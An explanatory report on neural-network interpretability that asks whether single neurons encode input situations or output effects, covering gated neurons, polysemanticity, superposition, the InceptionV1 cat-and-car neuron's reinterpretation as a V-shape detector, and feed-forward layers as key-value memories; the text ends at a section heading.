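# Do Individual Neurons Encode Situations or the Actions They Trigger?

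## What a neuron reads and what it writes

A neuron in an artificial neural network takes in a list of numbers, weights them, and outputs a single number, called its activation. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model from Alibaba of the kind used in chatbots, has 442,368 neurons. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, but nobody specifies what each neuron should do. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work that out from the finished network.

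A neuron fires when its activation is far from zero. An input-side description of a neuron lists the contexts in which it fires, such as "text about sailing". An output-side description gives the effect of its firing, such as "makes the word *boat* more likely". Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several inputs that seem unrelated. The best-known example is a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Contexts that seem unrelated as inputs may still require the same output. How often they do is an empirical question, and stating it precisely takes a little arithmetic.

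### The arithmetic of one neuron

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each position separately, and their hidden units are the neurons this report is about. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the model then converts the logits into probabilities.

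Write *x* for the residual stream as a feed-forward layer receives it, after a step that rescales it to a standard size. Each neuron in the layer has a list of read weights *r*, one number *b* called the bias, and a write vector *w* that is as long as the residual stream. Then:

activation: *a* = *f*(*r* · *x* + *b*)

output: *a* × *w*

The dot product *r* · *x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when *x* points in the same direction as *r*. Many recent models leave out the bias. The function *f* is nonlinear, and the simplest choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer sums the outputs of all its neurons and adds the total to the residual stream.

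Since the logits come from a plain multiplication, one neuron's contribution to them is easy to calculate. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the neuron's direct effect on a token's logit as *a* × (*w* · *u*), where *u* is that token's column in the unembedding matrix. The direct effect excludes any effect the neuron has through later layers, which read the stream after *a* × *w* has been added to it.

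Most large models now use a more complicated neuron. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried feed-forward layers in which every neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them. In the variant called SwiGLU,

*a* = Swish(*g* · *x*) × (*v* · *x*)

where *g* holds the gate weights, *v* holds a second set of read weights, and Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)). Swish is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, close to zero when *z* is large and negative, and dips to about −0.28 in between. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048, since each neuron now carried three sets of weights where it used to carry two. The gated model still predicted held-out text better (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, lower being better). Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". SwiGLU has since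 become standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) records.

The gate allows a neuron's activation to be strongly negative. If *g* · *x* is large and positive while *v* · *x* is large and negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of *w*, which lowers the score of every token that *w* would have raised. Researchers therefore often treat the two signs of a neuron's activation, called its poles, as separate units. Which pole is called positive is a convention, since flipping the signs of both *v* and *w* doesn't change the neuron's behaviour.

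Swish's small dip below zero can reverse a neuron's effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B that mostly suppresses the token *again*. On the token *once*, where *again* is a plausible continuation, the gate reading is slightly negative, so the activation changes sign and the neuron promotes *again*.

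The architecture does not tie what a neuron reads to what it writes. Gerstner and Schütze compared the directions of the three weight vectors for every neuron in twelve gated models. They counted a neuron as writing along a direction it also reads if the cosine between the two vectors was above 0.5 or below −0.5 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons met that test, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. One such neuron, in OLMo-7B, fires when the stream already contains a prediction of *review* and strengthens that prediction. In the other three quarters of Llama's neurons, the write vector points mostly in a different direction, although many lean slightly towards what they read. So knowing the contexts in which a neuron fires is not enough to tell what it does there.

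### Two neurons with the same inputs

Suppose a toy model has a residual stream with five entries. The first is large when the text has just mentioned traffic, and the second when it has just mentioned strawberries. The third, fourth and fifth feed the logits of the tokens *jam*, *lights* and *yoghurt*, respectively. A plain ReLU neuron has read weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), a bias of −0.5 and the write vector (0, 0, 2, 0, 0).

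After "they sat for two hours in traffic", let the stream be (2, 0, 0, 0, 0). The neuron computes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and adds 1.5 × (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) to the stream, which raises the logit of *jam* by 3. After "she spread her toast with strawberry", let the stream be (0, 1.5, 0, 0, 0). The activation is 1, and the logit of *jam* rises by 2. Someone who read only the contexts would see two unrelated topics, traffic and breakfast, and miss that the neuron promotes the same word in both.

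If the read weights stay the same and the write vector changes to (0, 0, 0, 2, 2), the neuron fires in the same places with the same strength, and it raises *lights* and *yoghurt* together.

| Last word of the context | Activation | First write vector | Second write vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| traffic | 1.5 | *jam* +3 | *lights* +3, *yoghurt* +3 |
| strawberry | 1 | *jam* +2 | *lights* +2, *yoghurt* +2 |
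| neither | 0 | no change | no change |

Each time the second neuron fires, half of its effect doesn't fit the context. A rise of 3 in a logit multiplies the token's odds against any unaffected token by about 20, so "traffic yoghurt" becomes about twenty times likelier. This hardly matters if its probability started at one in a billion, but if it started at one in a hundred, other neurons will have to lower it again.

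A gated neuron can avoid the problem, for example with gate weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), second read weights (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) and the write vector (0, 0, 0, 2, −2). After *traffic* the activation is about 3.5, so *lights* rises by 7 and *yoghurt* falls by 7. After *strawberry* the activation is about −1.8, so *yoghurt* rises by 3.7 and *lights* falls by the same amount. The neuron does two unrelated jobs cleanly, one when its activation is positive and the other when it is negative. Whether to call it one mixed neuron or two clean half-neurons is partly a matter of convention, and published counts of "clean" neurons depend on that choice.

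### Why "it always writes the same thing" is no answer

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because its activation varies with the context while the vector that the activation multiplies stays the same. This is true of every neuron in every transformer, since training sets the write vector and the model doesn't change it while running. The fixed vector therefore doesn't show that a polysemantic neuron's contexts share an output effect, and it can't be used to distinguish the jam neuron from the lights-and-yoghurt neuron.

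On the input side, too, fixed weights do not show that a neuron represents only one thing. Every plain neuron has the same read weights in all contexts, so it always responds to how far the residual stream points along *r*. If that counted as representing one thing, no neuron could be polysemantic.

Two claims about a neuron's write vector are worth testing. The first is that the vector has one meaning, so that the tokens it raises, or the later neurons it drives, fit under a short description. The second is that the model uses the vector for one purpose, rather than for different purposes in different places. Testing either claim requires a baseline. Even a random vector has ten tokens that it raises most, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more, and a determined reader can often find a theme in ten words. A theme is evidence of meaning only if random vectors produce such themes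 less often.

### The tools

The oldest way to study a neuron is to collect its top-activating examples. Researchers run the model over a large body of text, record the neuron's activation at each token, and read the passages where it was highest. Gerstner and Schütze searched 20 million tokens this way. The method takes little compute, but it describes only what activates the neuron. It also covers only a small part of the neuron's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues relay a warning about "interpretability illusions", in which a neuron's moderate activations can suggest a quite different interpretation from its strongest ones.

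For the output side, the quickest tool is the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens that vector promotes. Applied to a write vector, it gives the direct effects in the formula above. Many variants now exist, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), a guide by a pseudonymous writer, arranges them in a family tree. The plain version misses anything a neuron does through later layers. Ferrando and colleagues describe two kinds of neuron whose function a list of promoted tokens would not show. Some control how much a later attention head attends to the first token of the text, and others adjust the model's confidence by writing in directions to which the unembedding matrix barely responds.

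Ablation also captures indirect effects. The experimenter sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to its average, lets the rest of the model run, and measures what changes. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, describe an early case from a network that classifies photographs of scenes, where removing a single unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percentage points. Ablation can overstate a neuron's importance, because zero may be a value that later layers never normally receive, which would make the damage partly an artefact. It can also understate a neuron's importance, because later components sometimes compensate for the missing neuron.

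Steering is the reverse operation, in which researchers add a vector to the model's internal state, or force a unit on, and observe the output. The website *Neuron Persona Library* did this for each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B, adding the neuron's write vector to the residual stream in one run and subtracting it in another, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model named someone or something other than an AI. For example, it claimed to be a smallpox virus when the write vector of one neuron in layer 7 was added. But the vectors added or subtracted were at least 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream, to which thousands of neurons normally contribute, and the website tried only this one prompt. The replies therefore show what a write vector can do when it overwhelms the rest of the residual stream, which may be very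 different from what it does ordinarily.

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they suspect that the neuron is the wrong unit. An SAE is a second network, trained to approximate a vector of activations as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in activation space that someone proposes as a unit of meaning, and it need not line up with any neuron. The SAE computes a strength for each feature, using ReLU to set most strengths to zero, then adds up the features weighted by their strengths. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total strength, and the second penalty keeps the number of active features small.

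SAEs became popular because researchers had largely given up on neurons. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is the network's most natural computational unit but not a natural unit for human understanding. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do, which removes one reason for abandoning neurons. Switching to SAE features would not settle the question about inputs and outputs anyway, because a feature, like a neuron, is active in certain contexts and adds a certain direction, and the contexts can fail to match the direction's effect.

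### Four explanations for a mixed neuron

Suppose half of a neuron's top-activating examples are traffic reports and half are breakfast recipes. The neuron may be promoting the same token in both, such as *jam*. If so, ablating it should make that token less likely in both sets of passages, and the token should make sense in both. The second condition is needed because a neuron that promotes *lights* and *yoghurt* everywhere would pass the first, even though *yoghurt* is out of place in traffic reports and *lights* in recipes. Cammarata gives a real example of a shared output effect in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. An automated tool had attributed several unrelated jobs to a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. On inspection, the neuron was often firing where *boat* was about to come next. The tool had missed this because it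 looked only at the text before the firing. Cammarata reports this in a footnote and gives no count, so the example shows that the error happens but not how common it is.

The contexts may instead share a property of the input that the reader has missed. Ferrando and colleagues mention neurons that fire only within certain ranges of positions in a text. The examples for such a neuron would seem random to someone looking at the words. To test a suspected property, one can write new passages that have it on a fresh topic, and others that lack it on the old topics, and check whether the activation follows the property or the topic.

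The passages that activate a neuron may sometimes share a property that isn't visible in the text, because the neuron's input is the residual stream rather than the words. The *again* neuron in OLMo-7B has strong negative activations in passages with no evident connection to *again*. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the stream in those passages points slightly towards "minus *again*" as a side effect of other content, and that the neuron cancels this stray component. If this hypothesis is right, passages that seem unrelated share a single condition inside the model.

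This also makes it harder to distinguish a shared input from a shared output. Earlier layers may already have computed that *jam* is likely, and the neuron may simply read that prediction. Its contexts then share an input property, which is the predicted output itself. The read weights can show whether this is happening. In the toy example, the neuron reads traffic and strawberries as separate directions, so the two are first combined in this neuron. In the *review* neuron, the various contexts were already combined earlier in the model.

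A neuron may also be an arbitrary mixture, doing two unrelated things because training happened to put them in the same place. This is hard to show because the two things may have a connection that nobody has thought of. Positive evidence would look like the second toy neuron. Ablating the neuron in traffic reports would damage one set of predictions, and ablating it in recipes would damage an unrelated set. In each setting, part of the write vector would also promote tokens that don't belong there, and ideally other neurons would visibly suppress them.

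Finally, later layers may use the same vector differently in different contexts. Each later neuron takes its own dot product with the whole residual stream, so the contribution *a* × *w* may make it fire in one context but not in another. Feucht and Bau describe a similar effect in a network that generates pictures. Forcing its "door" units on made the network draw extra doors only where a door was reasonable, and none appeared when the units were forced on in the sky. In a language model, this would show up as a direct effect that stays the same across contexts and a total effect, measured by ablation with the later layers running, that differs. Neither top-activating examples nor the logit lens can reveal this, so researchers have to trace which later neurons respond. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trace both the upstream neurons that drive a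 neuron and the downstream ones that use its output, and allow its role to vary with the context.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers observe that some neurons fire for unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. Much of the literature moves straight from this observation to one proposed cause, superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

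However, there is a good reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. Without the function *f*, one could rotate the hidden layer in any way and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's output, so individual neurons would have no special status. But *f* breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. Ferrando and colleagues explain that this encourages features to align with neurons but does not force them to.

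Polysemanticity can occur without superposition, even with only two neurons. If one feature produces the activations (1, 1) and another produces (1, −1), the first neuron has an activation of 1 for both, so its top-activating examples will be a mixture. This mixture results only from the choice of axes. The two features are at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees recovers both without error.

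If a third feature is added to the same two dimensions, with the three directions 120 degrees apart, every pair has a cosine of −0.5. Reading off one feature then picks up interference from the other two, and no rotation gives each feature its own neuron. This is superposition, and it makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable here. The interference can be much weaker with thousands of dimensions, because such a space has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If few features are active at once, the errors are rare as well as small. Toy networks trained on artificial data do use superposition when their features are rare.

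So superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but not the reverse. A neuron may look polysemantic because its features are rotated, or because its contexts share an output or an unnoticed input property. Establishing superposition in a real model requires showing that the model holds more features than dimensions, which means counting features. Tigges and colleagues point out that even whether a neuron counts as monosemantic or polysemantic depends on what one accepts as a single concept.

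## The image neuron that responded to cats and cars

Research on superposition in trained networks began with an image classifier called InceptionV1. It won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge, as *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* notes. The task is to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. InceptionV1 has nine main layers, named mixed3a to mixed5b (3a to 5b for short). Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons and passes it through ReLU, and the network repeats this at every position in the image. The network has no residual stream, so a neuron affects the output only through its weights to the next layer.

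### The first reading

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried to explain this network neuron by neuron. They found simple explanations for most of the neurons they studied, including some that had puzzled them at first. Neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55) was an exception. It fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Feature Visualization* (2017) had already shown the same neuron as one of the "strange mixtures of ideas" that made single neurons look like the wrong unit of study.

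Both works used feature visualization, which produces a picture that makes a chosen neuron fire strongly. The procedure starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, changes the pixels to increase it, and repeats. This usually yields only one picture, so the 2017 article added a "diversity term", which rewards a batch of pictures for differing from each other. For 4e:55, the batch contained cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues saw the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and concluded that the neuron responded to each of these, "not some subtle shared feature".

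That is weak evidence for a negative claim. In the same essay, Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in layer 3b detect curves. They visualized the neurons, checked real photographs, drew artificial curves, and rotated images to see one neuron stop responding as a neighbouring one started. They also examined the incoming weights, looked at which later neurons used the result, and rebuilt the detector by setting the weights by hand. For 4e:55 they cited the visualization, and the 2017 article had shown some photographs. They reported no test designed to find a common property, such as a drawing of a cat's head in outline, without fur.

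If a reader can't see a common property, that is weak evidence that none exists. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes the general point that a model's concepts need not be ones people already have. For instance, a researcher who knew little thermodynamics might not recognise a direction that tracked entropy. The cat-and-car neuron still became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* uses it to introduce them to beginners, with the hedge "as far as anyone can tell".

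Olah and colleagues cared about such neurons because the weights between them are hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret any of those connections individually.

### The car detector and the dog neurons

"Zoom In" bases its explanation for polysemantic neurons on a second example. Layer 4c has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, its output goes to several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than to another car neuron.

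Olah and colleagues thought this showed that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate", because the network already had a clean car neuron and then mixed its signal with something else. They suggested that this mixing, which they called superposition, saved neurons. A photograph seldom shows both a car and a dog, so a later layer could usually distinguish which of the two had activated the dog neurons, and the network would not have to reserve a neuron for cars.

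The storage explanation requires a car signal to go in and something later to retrieve it. *Zoom In* shows the weights for the first step and infers the second. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah in 2019, now says that "nothing reads that combination". He has seen no other circuit like it and knows of no other published example.

### V shapes and round shapes

Cammarata's essay of October 2026 also rejects the original account of 4e:55. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a summary of the essay in the Chinese trade press, he now thinks the neuron detects a V-shaped outline. It fires for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the tapering front of a car and the V-shaped sprays of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

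In InceptionV1, a "negative response" can only mean that the weighted sum is negative before ReLU sets it to zero. The next layer receives the same zero whether the picture shows a football or something that has no effect on the neuron. The negative response to round shapes is therefore evidence about which inputs affect 4e:55, but not about what the neuron passes on to later layers.

Leiphone describes two changes in method behind the new account. Cammarata's team adjusted the visualization procedure to stay close to the activations that real photographs produce. They also looked for images that minimize the neuron's activation, in addition to those that maximize it.

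### How the visualization misled

Feature visualization adds something to the picture only if it makes the neuron fire more, which is why Olah and colleagues trusted it. But the most recognisable thing in the picture may not account for most of the firing.

Suppose a neuron receives a "pointed outline" signal with a weight of 2 and a "whiskers" signal with a weight of 0.3, and that each signal is either 0 or 1. A flame produces an activation of 2 and a cat produces 2.3. The optimizer will add whiskers because they raise the activation slightly, and anyone looking at the resulting image will see a cat, even though the outline supplies almost nine tenths of the activation. Leiphone's summary gives a similar explanation for 4e:55. Cats and dogs are so common in ImageNet, and their features so strong, that whiskers and fur appear in the optimized images, and researchers mistook these extras for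 the main thing the neuron detects.

For the supposed dog neurons, the problem was that the search increases activation step by step, so it could stop at a nearby peak instead of the highest one. InceptionV1 has many dog-related neurons, so the search tended to get stuck in what Leiphone calls a basin of dog images.

The 2017 article itself includes an example of this kind of error. One neuron in layer 4a seemed from its optimized image to detect the top of a dog's head. More varied images, some without eyes, suggested that it responded mostly to fur texture, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. *Feature Visualization* also warned that the diversity term could make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in the optimized images.

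Still, the whiskers in the toy example raise the activation. A neuron that responds even slightly to whiskers responds somewhat more to cats than to flames, and calling the whiskers an artefact of the method would hide this difference. Measuring the difference in 4e:55 would require comparing its activations on cats with those on other pointed things that have similar outlines.

### Is "V shape" a description fitted afterwards?

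Given any two pictures, a person who wants to find something in common can usually do so. Cammarata's new account of the dog neurons illustrates the problem. He now thinks that they detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. That description would suit a cat's face and the front of a car just as well as "V shape" does, so these two pictures cannot decide between them. Other pictures can:

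| Picture | Reported response of 4e:55 | If it detects V shapes, as opposed to round ones | If it detects things facing the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | fires | should fire | should fire |
| Car front | fires | should fire | should fire |
| Fox face | fires | should fire | should fire |
| Cat legs | fires | unclear | should not fire |
| Flames | fires | should fire | should not fire |
| Water jets | fires | should fire | should not fire |
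| Round face | negative | should be negative | should fire |

The flames, the water jets and the round faces are the most informative examples here. Someone thinking only of cats and cars would not have expected a fireboat's spray to matter, since a fireboat has no fur, eyes or headlights. The foxes add much less, because the 2017 caption already listed them. The cat legs, which *Zoom In* treated as a separate thing that the neuron detects, are hard to fit to the description. Two legs might make an upside-down V, but a description loose enough to include them is hard to refute.

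It also matters whether Cammarata looked at the flames and the water jets before or after he chose the description "V shape". Leiphone lists them as things that activate the neuron, not as predictions written down beforehand. If Cammarata saw them first and chose "V shape" because it covered them, they are part of the data he fitted the description to. They would still be some evidence for it, since one short phrase that covers five kinds of picture is better than a list of five. But a defender of the old view could reply that the neuron is more mixed than anyone had thought. "Fireboat" is one of the ImageNet categories, so detecting water jets could help the network recognize fireboats, which has nothing to do with cats.

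An apparent theme could also arise by chance. *Feature Visualization* found that random directions in activation space often seem interpretable, although less often than neurons do. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) cite cases where standard methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. They argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives.

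Such tests would be easy to run on 4e:55 by following the work on curve detectors. One could draw plain Vs on an empty background, vary the angle between the arms, and rotate them. Rotation matters because a flame narrows upwards while a cat's face narrows towards the chin, and if a V of any size may point in any direction, almost every photograph contains one. One could also photograph a boxy van and a wedge-shaped sports car from the front. If the neuron responds to car fronts as such, both should activate it about equally, but if Cammarata is right, the van should activate it much less. Finally, someone who had never seen the neuron's top images could use the phrase "V shapes, not round ones" to guess its activation on new photographs. A description that passed these tests would be hard to dismiss as a story made up afterwards. For now, "V shape" is a better account than "cats and cars",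 mainly because of the flames and the water jets, but it has been tested much less than the curve detectors had been in 2020.

### A shared input

If the V account is right, the cats and the cars belong together because of how they look, and the first researchers overlooked a property of the input. This explanation competes with those based on a shared output effect. The case is quite unlike one in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), where a language-model neuron adds *John* both for a piece of password-cracking software and for a Gospel writer.

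The V account doesn't specify what the neuron does to later layers. This is a general weakness of the method. *Interpretable and Testable Vision* (2025) argues that feature visualization offers no way to check whether what it reveals drives a model's behaviour. Perhaps 4e:55 also has a single effect. It might, for example, lower the scores of balls and other round objects, which would be useful both in pictures of cats and in pictures of cars. One could test this by ablating the neuron on both kinds of picture and comparing which category scores change.

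Leiphone does report some work on the output side of the car-and-dog circuit. Cammarata's team had AI agents run ablations and trace gradients through the circuit, which shows how strongly a small change in one neuron would affect another. By their account, the car signal from layer 4c reaches neurons that mark an object as facing forwards, then continues into deeper layers and divides between the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs. A forward-facing car and a forward-facing dog thus share an input property, pose, which the later layers use to produce different classifications. Because the two are unified only by that input property, someone who looked only at the final categories would still find cars and dogs mixed together.

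This account is compatible with Cammarata's remark that nothing reads the combination. *Zoom In* described superposition as needing a later neuron that recovers "car" from the combination of active dog neurons. If each of those neurons carries information about pose, later layers can use them individually.

### Retraining the network

The two famous examples cover only a handful of neurons, but Cammarata has broader evidence from training new networks. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Leiphone gives the old estimate as 5%. He now attributes this to flaws in the architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and to weak visualization tools, which made those layers look less interpretable than they were.

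To test this, he kept the model size and training data the same but added design changes that the field had since adopted to help deep layers learn. Leiphone mentions ConvNeXt, a 2022 family of image networks, as an example. In the last layer of the updated network, Cammarata found 99–100% of neurons easy to interpret. Better tools cannot fully explain this, because the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it today. Even there, he says, the neurons that are hardest to interpret seem to have spread into neighbouring subjects, a pattern he calls recursive generalization.

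The comparison is a problem for a simple version of superposition, in which a network mixes unrelated things because it has too few neurons. The mixing nearly disappeared even though the number of neurons barely changed. However, modern designs such as ConvNeXt also have connections that carry information past a layer. In InceptionV1, each layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need, so it may have had to represent more with the same number of neurons. Late layers that "overflow", in Cammarata's word, are what one would expect if superposition resulted from a shortage of neurons. The experiment shows that the mixing was avoidable, but it leaves open what the mixing consisted of.

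"Easily interpretable" is also a human judgement, open to the same doubts as "V shape". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Interpretable neurons are also easier to find in the last layer, because the category scores come directly from it and a neuron there can stand for a category or a group of similar ones. Cammarata does say, though, that the updated network is broadly legible from beginning to end.

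He then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes to test whether a lack of space causes neurons to combine unrelated things. He found that neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, whereas this explanation predicts many cat-and-car neurons. For example, one neuron in a small network would respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network would have separate neurons for specific kinds.

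The most extreme version of this experiment used layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. Because InceptionV1 has no connections that bypass a layer, all information had to pass through those ten. According to Leiphone, all ten were interpretable. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others took over detecting various round shapes.

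This is a serious test because superposition could have appeared strongly, and it didn't appear. But the theory predicts superposition more strongly for rare features, and the curves detected in layer 3b are in nearly every photograph. Merging similar curve detectors is therefore a sensible response to a lack of space. A network can also discard information, and its loss of accuracy would indicate how much it discarded. A stricter test would limit the space in a layer whose features are rare, such as particular animals and vehicles, and penalise the network heavily for each feature it dropped.

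Other work on the original InceptionV1 suggests that its neurons are not always the best units of analysis. Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five billion activations from the early layers and found that some previously uninterpretable neurons contribute to interpretable features. By contrast, Leiphone reports that the features Cammarata extracted this way responded several times more broadly than the neurons did. Gorton's result doesn't require superposition, since features rotated relative to the neurons would produce it too. But the neurons Gorton studied are near the start of the network, so overloaded late layers cannot explain why they had been hard to interpret.

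## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories, and neurons said to hold facts

Researchers learned a lot about what activated the cat-and-car neuron, but little about how its firing affected the output. That effect is easier to study in a language model, because the logit lens shows which tokens a neuron's write vector promotes. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) used the logit lens to compare the texts that activate a neuron with the tokens it promotes. Their picture of neurons as memory cells shaped years of later work, including the stronger claim that a handful of neurons holds each fact a model has learned. Both ideas come from experiments on small, now outdated models. A weaker version of the memory-cell picture still holds up, but the claim about facts has held up less well.

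### From neurons to memory cells

Leaving out biases, a feed-forward layer with *n* neurons computes

output = *f*(*r*₁ · *x*) × *w*₁ + … + *f*(*r*ₙ · *x*) × *w*ₙ

A key-value memory, an older design for looking up associations, also consists of *n* pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key determines when the pair is relevant and the value is the content to return. Given a query *x*, the memory compares it with every key and returns a weighted average of the values:

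output = *p*₁ × *w*₁ + … + *p*ₙ × *w*ₙ

where *p*ᵢ = e^(*r*ᵢ · *x*) / (e^(*r*₁ · *x*) + … + e^(*r*ₙ · *x*))

So the read weights correspond to keys and the write vectors to values. The two formulas differ only in how they turn dot products into weights. If three keys have dot products of 2, 1 and 0 with the query, the memory gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1, while ReLU gives them weights of 2, 1 and 0. In the memory, a cell's weight falls when another key's dot product rises. A neuron's activation doesn't depend on the other neurons in its layer, so a text may activate very few of them or thousands.

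According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the researchers who introduced the transformer had already pointed out the resemblance. But it holds for any weights, even random ones, so it can't show what a trained layer contains. Geva and colleagues added the testable conjecture that each key matches a particular pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern. For instance, a neuron that fires after "open from 9 am to" should promote times of day.

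### What 160 keys matched

They tested a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 plain ReLU neurons, or 65,536 in all, and the researchers picked ten at random from each layer. They computed the activation of each of these 160 neurons on every prefix of every sentence in the training data. ("I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) A graduate student in language processing then read each neuron's 25 prefixes with the highest activations, described every pattern that occurred in at least three of them, and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

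The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow. One neuron in layer 1, for example, fired on prefixes that ended in *substitutes*, whatever the sentence was about. From layer 10 upwards, semantic patterns were more common. A neuron in layer 16 fired on prefixes about television shows, even though the prefixes had no word in common.

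A second test used no annotators. For each of 1,600 neurons, the researchers deleted one token from each of the neuron's top 50 prefixes and measured how much its activation changed. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first. The effect of deleting the last token was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there depend less on the most recent word.

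Finding a pattern in every neuron is limited evidence, because a pattern had to appear in only three of 25 prefixes. Geva and colleagues thought that random sentences would rarely meet this threshold, but they didn't measure how often they would. The patterns' coverage of 65–80% of the prefixes is better evidence, since a few coincidences could not produce it.

They also published the full list of prefixes for one neuron in layer 5, and 21 of the 25 end in the word *press*. In some, a video-game player is about to press a button. Others concern journalists, and in one a wrestler performs a "gorilla press". A reader who sorted these prefixes by topic would call the neuron polysemantic, although nearly all of them share an input property, their last word. Their likely continuations differ. The name of a button is likely to follow "players to press", while *conference* should follow "at the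 post-match press". The neuron is therefore a poor example of many contexts that need the same next token. It may mark the word for later layers, where other components can separate its senses.

### Comparing keys with values

To measure the output side, Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that each neuron's write vector promoted most was the token that came next in the neuron's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never was. From layer 11 the share of neurons with a match rose, reaching 3.5% at most. A random guess from the model's vocabulary of about 270,000 words would be right 0.0004% of the time.

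The test requires an exact token match, so a neuron that fires before the names of drinks and promotes *tea* most strongly would fail if its top prefix continued with *coffee*. But the test's baseline, a random guess, is easy to beat because a few common words make up much of any text. A write vector that promoted *the* would match far more often than one that promoted a random word, whatever its neuron responded to.

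The researchers also looked at the 100 write vectors that most strongly favoured a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. Even in this group, 54 vectors favoured a token that didn't follow any of the neuron's top 50 prefixes. Agreement varied widely among the other 46. One neuron promoted *part*, and 92% of its top prefixes did continue with *part*, as in "owing in large part". Agreement was 68% for a neuron that promoted *each* and 4% for one that promoted *jail*.

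Even a neuron with a clear prediction seldom determines its layer's prediction by itself. Across 4,000 passages held out of training, a typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, or roughly 400 to 2,000. Geva and colleagues compared the top token of the layer's summed output with the top token of each write vector. In at least 68% of cases, none matched. The true share of predictions that come from a combination of neurons is probably higher still, since one of the layer's 4,096 vectors can match by coincidence. In 60% of the matches, the token was a common word such as *the* or *of*.

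The same happened when the layer's output was added to the residual stream. The leading prediction usually did not change. When it did, it usually became a third token that had ranked first in neither the stream nor the layer's output.

### Themes in the write vectors

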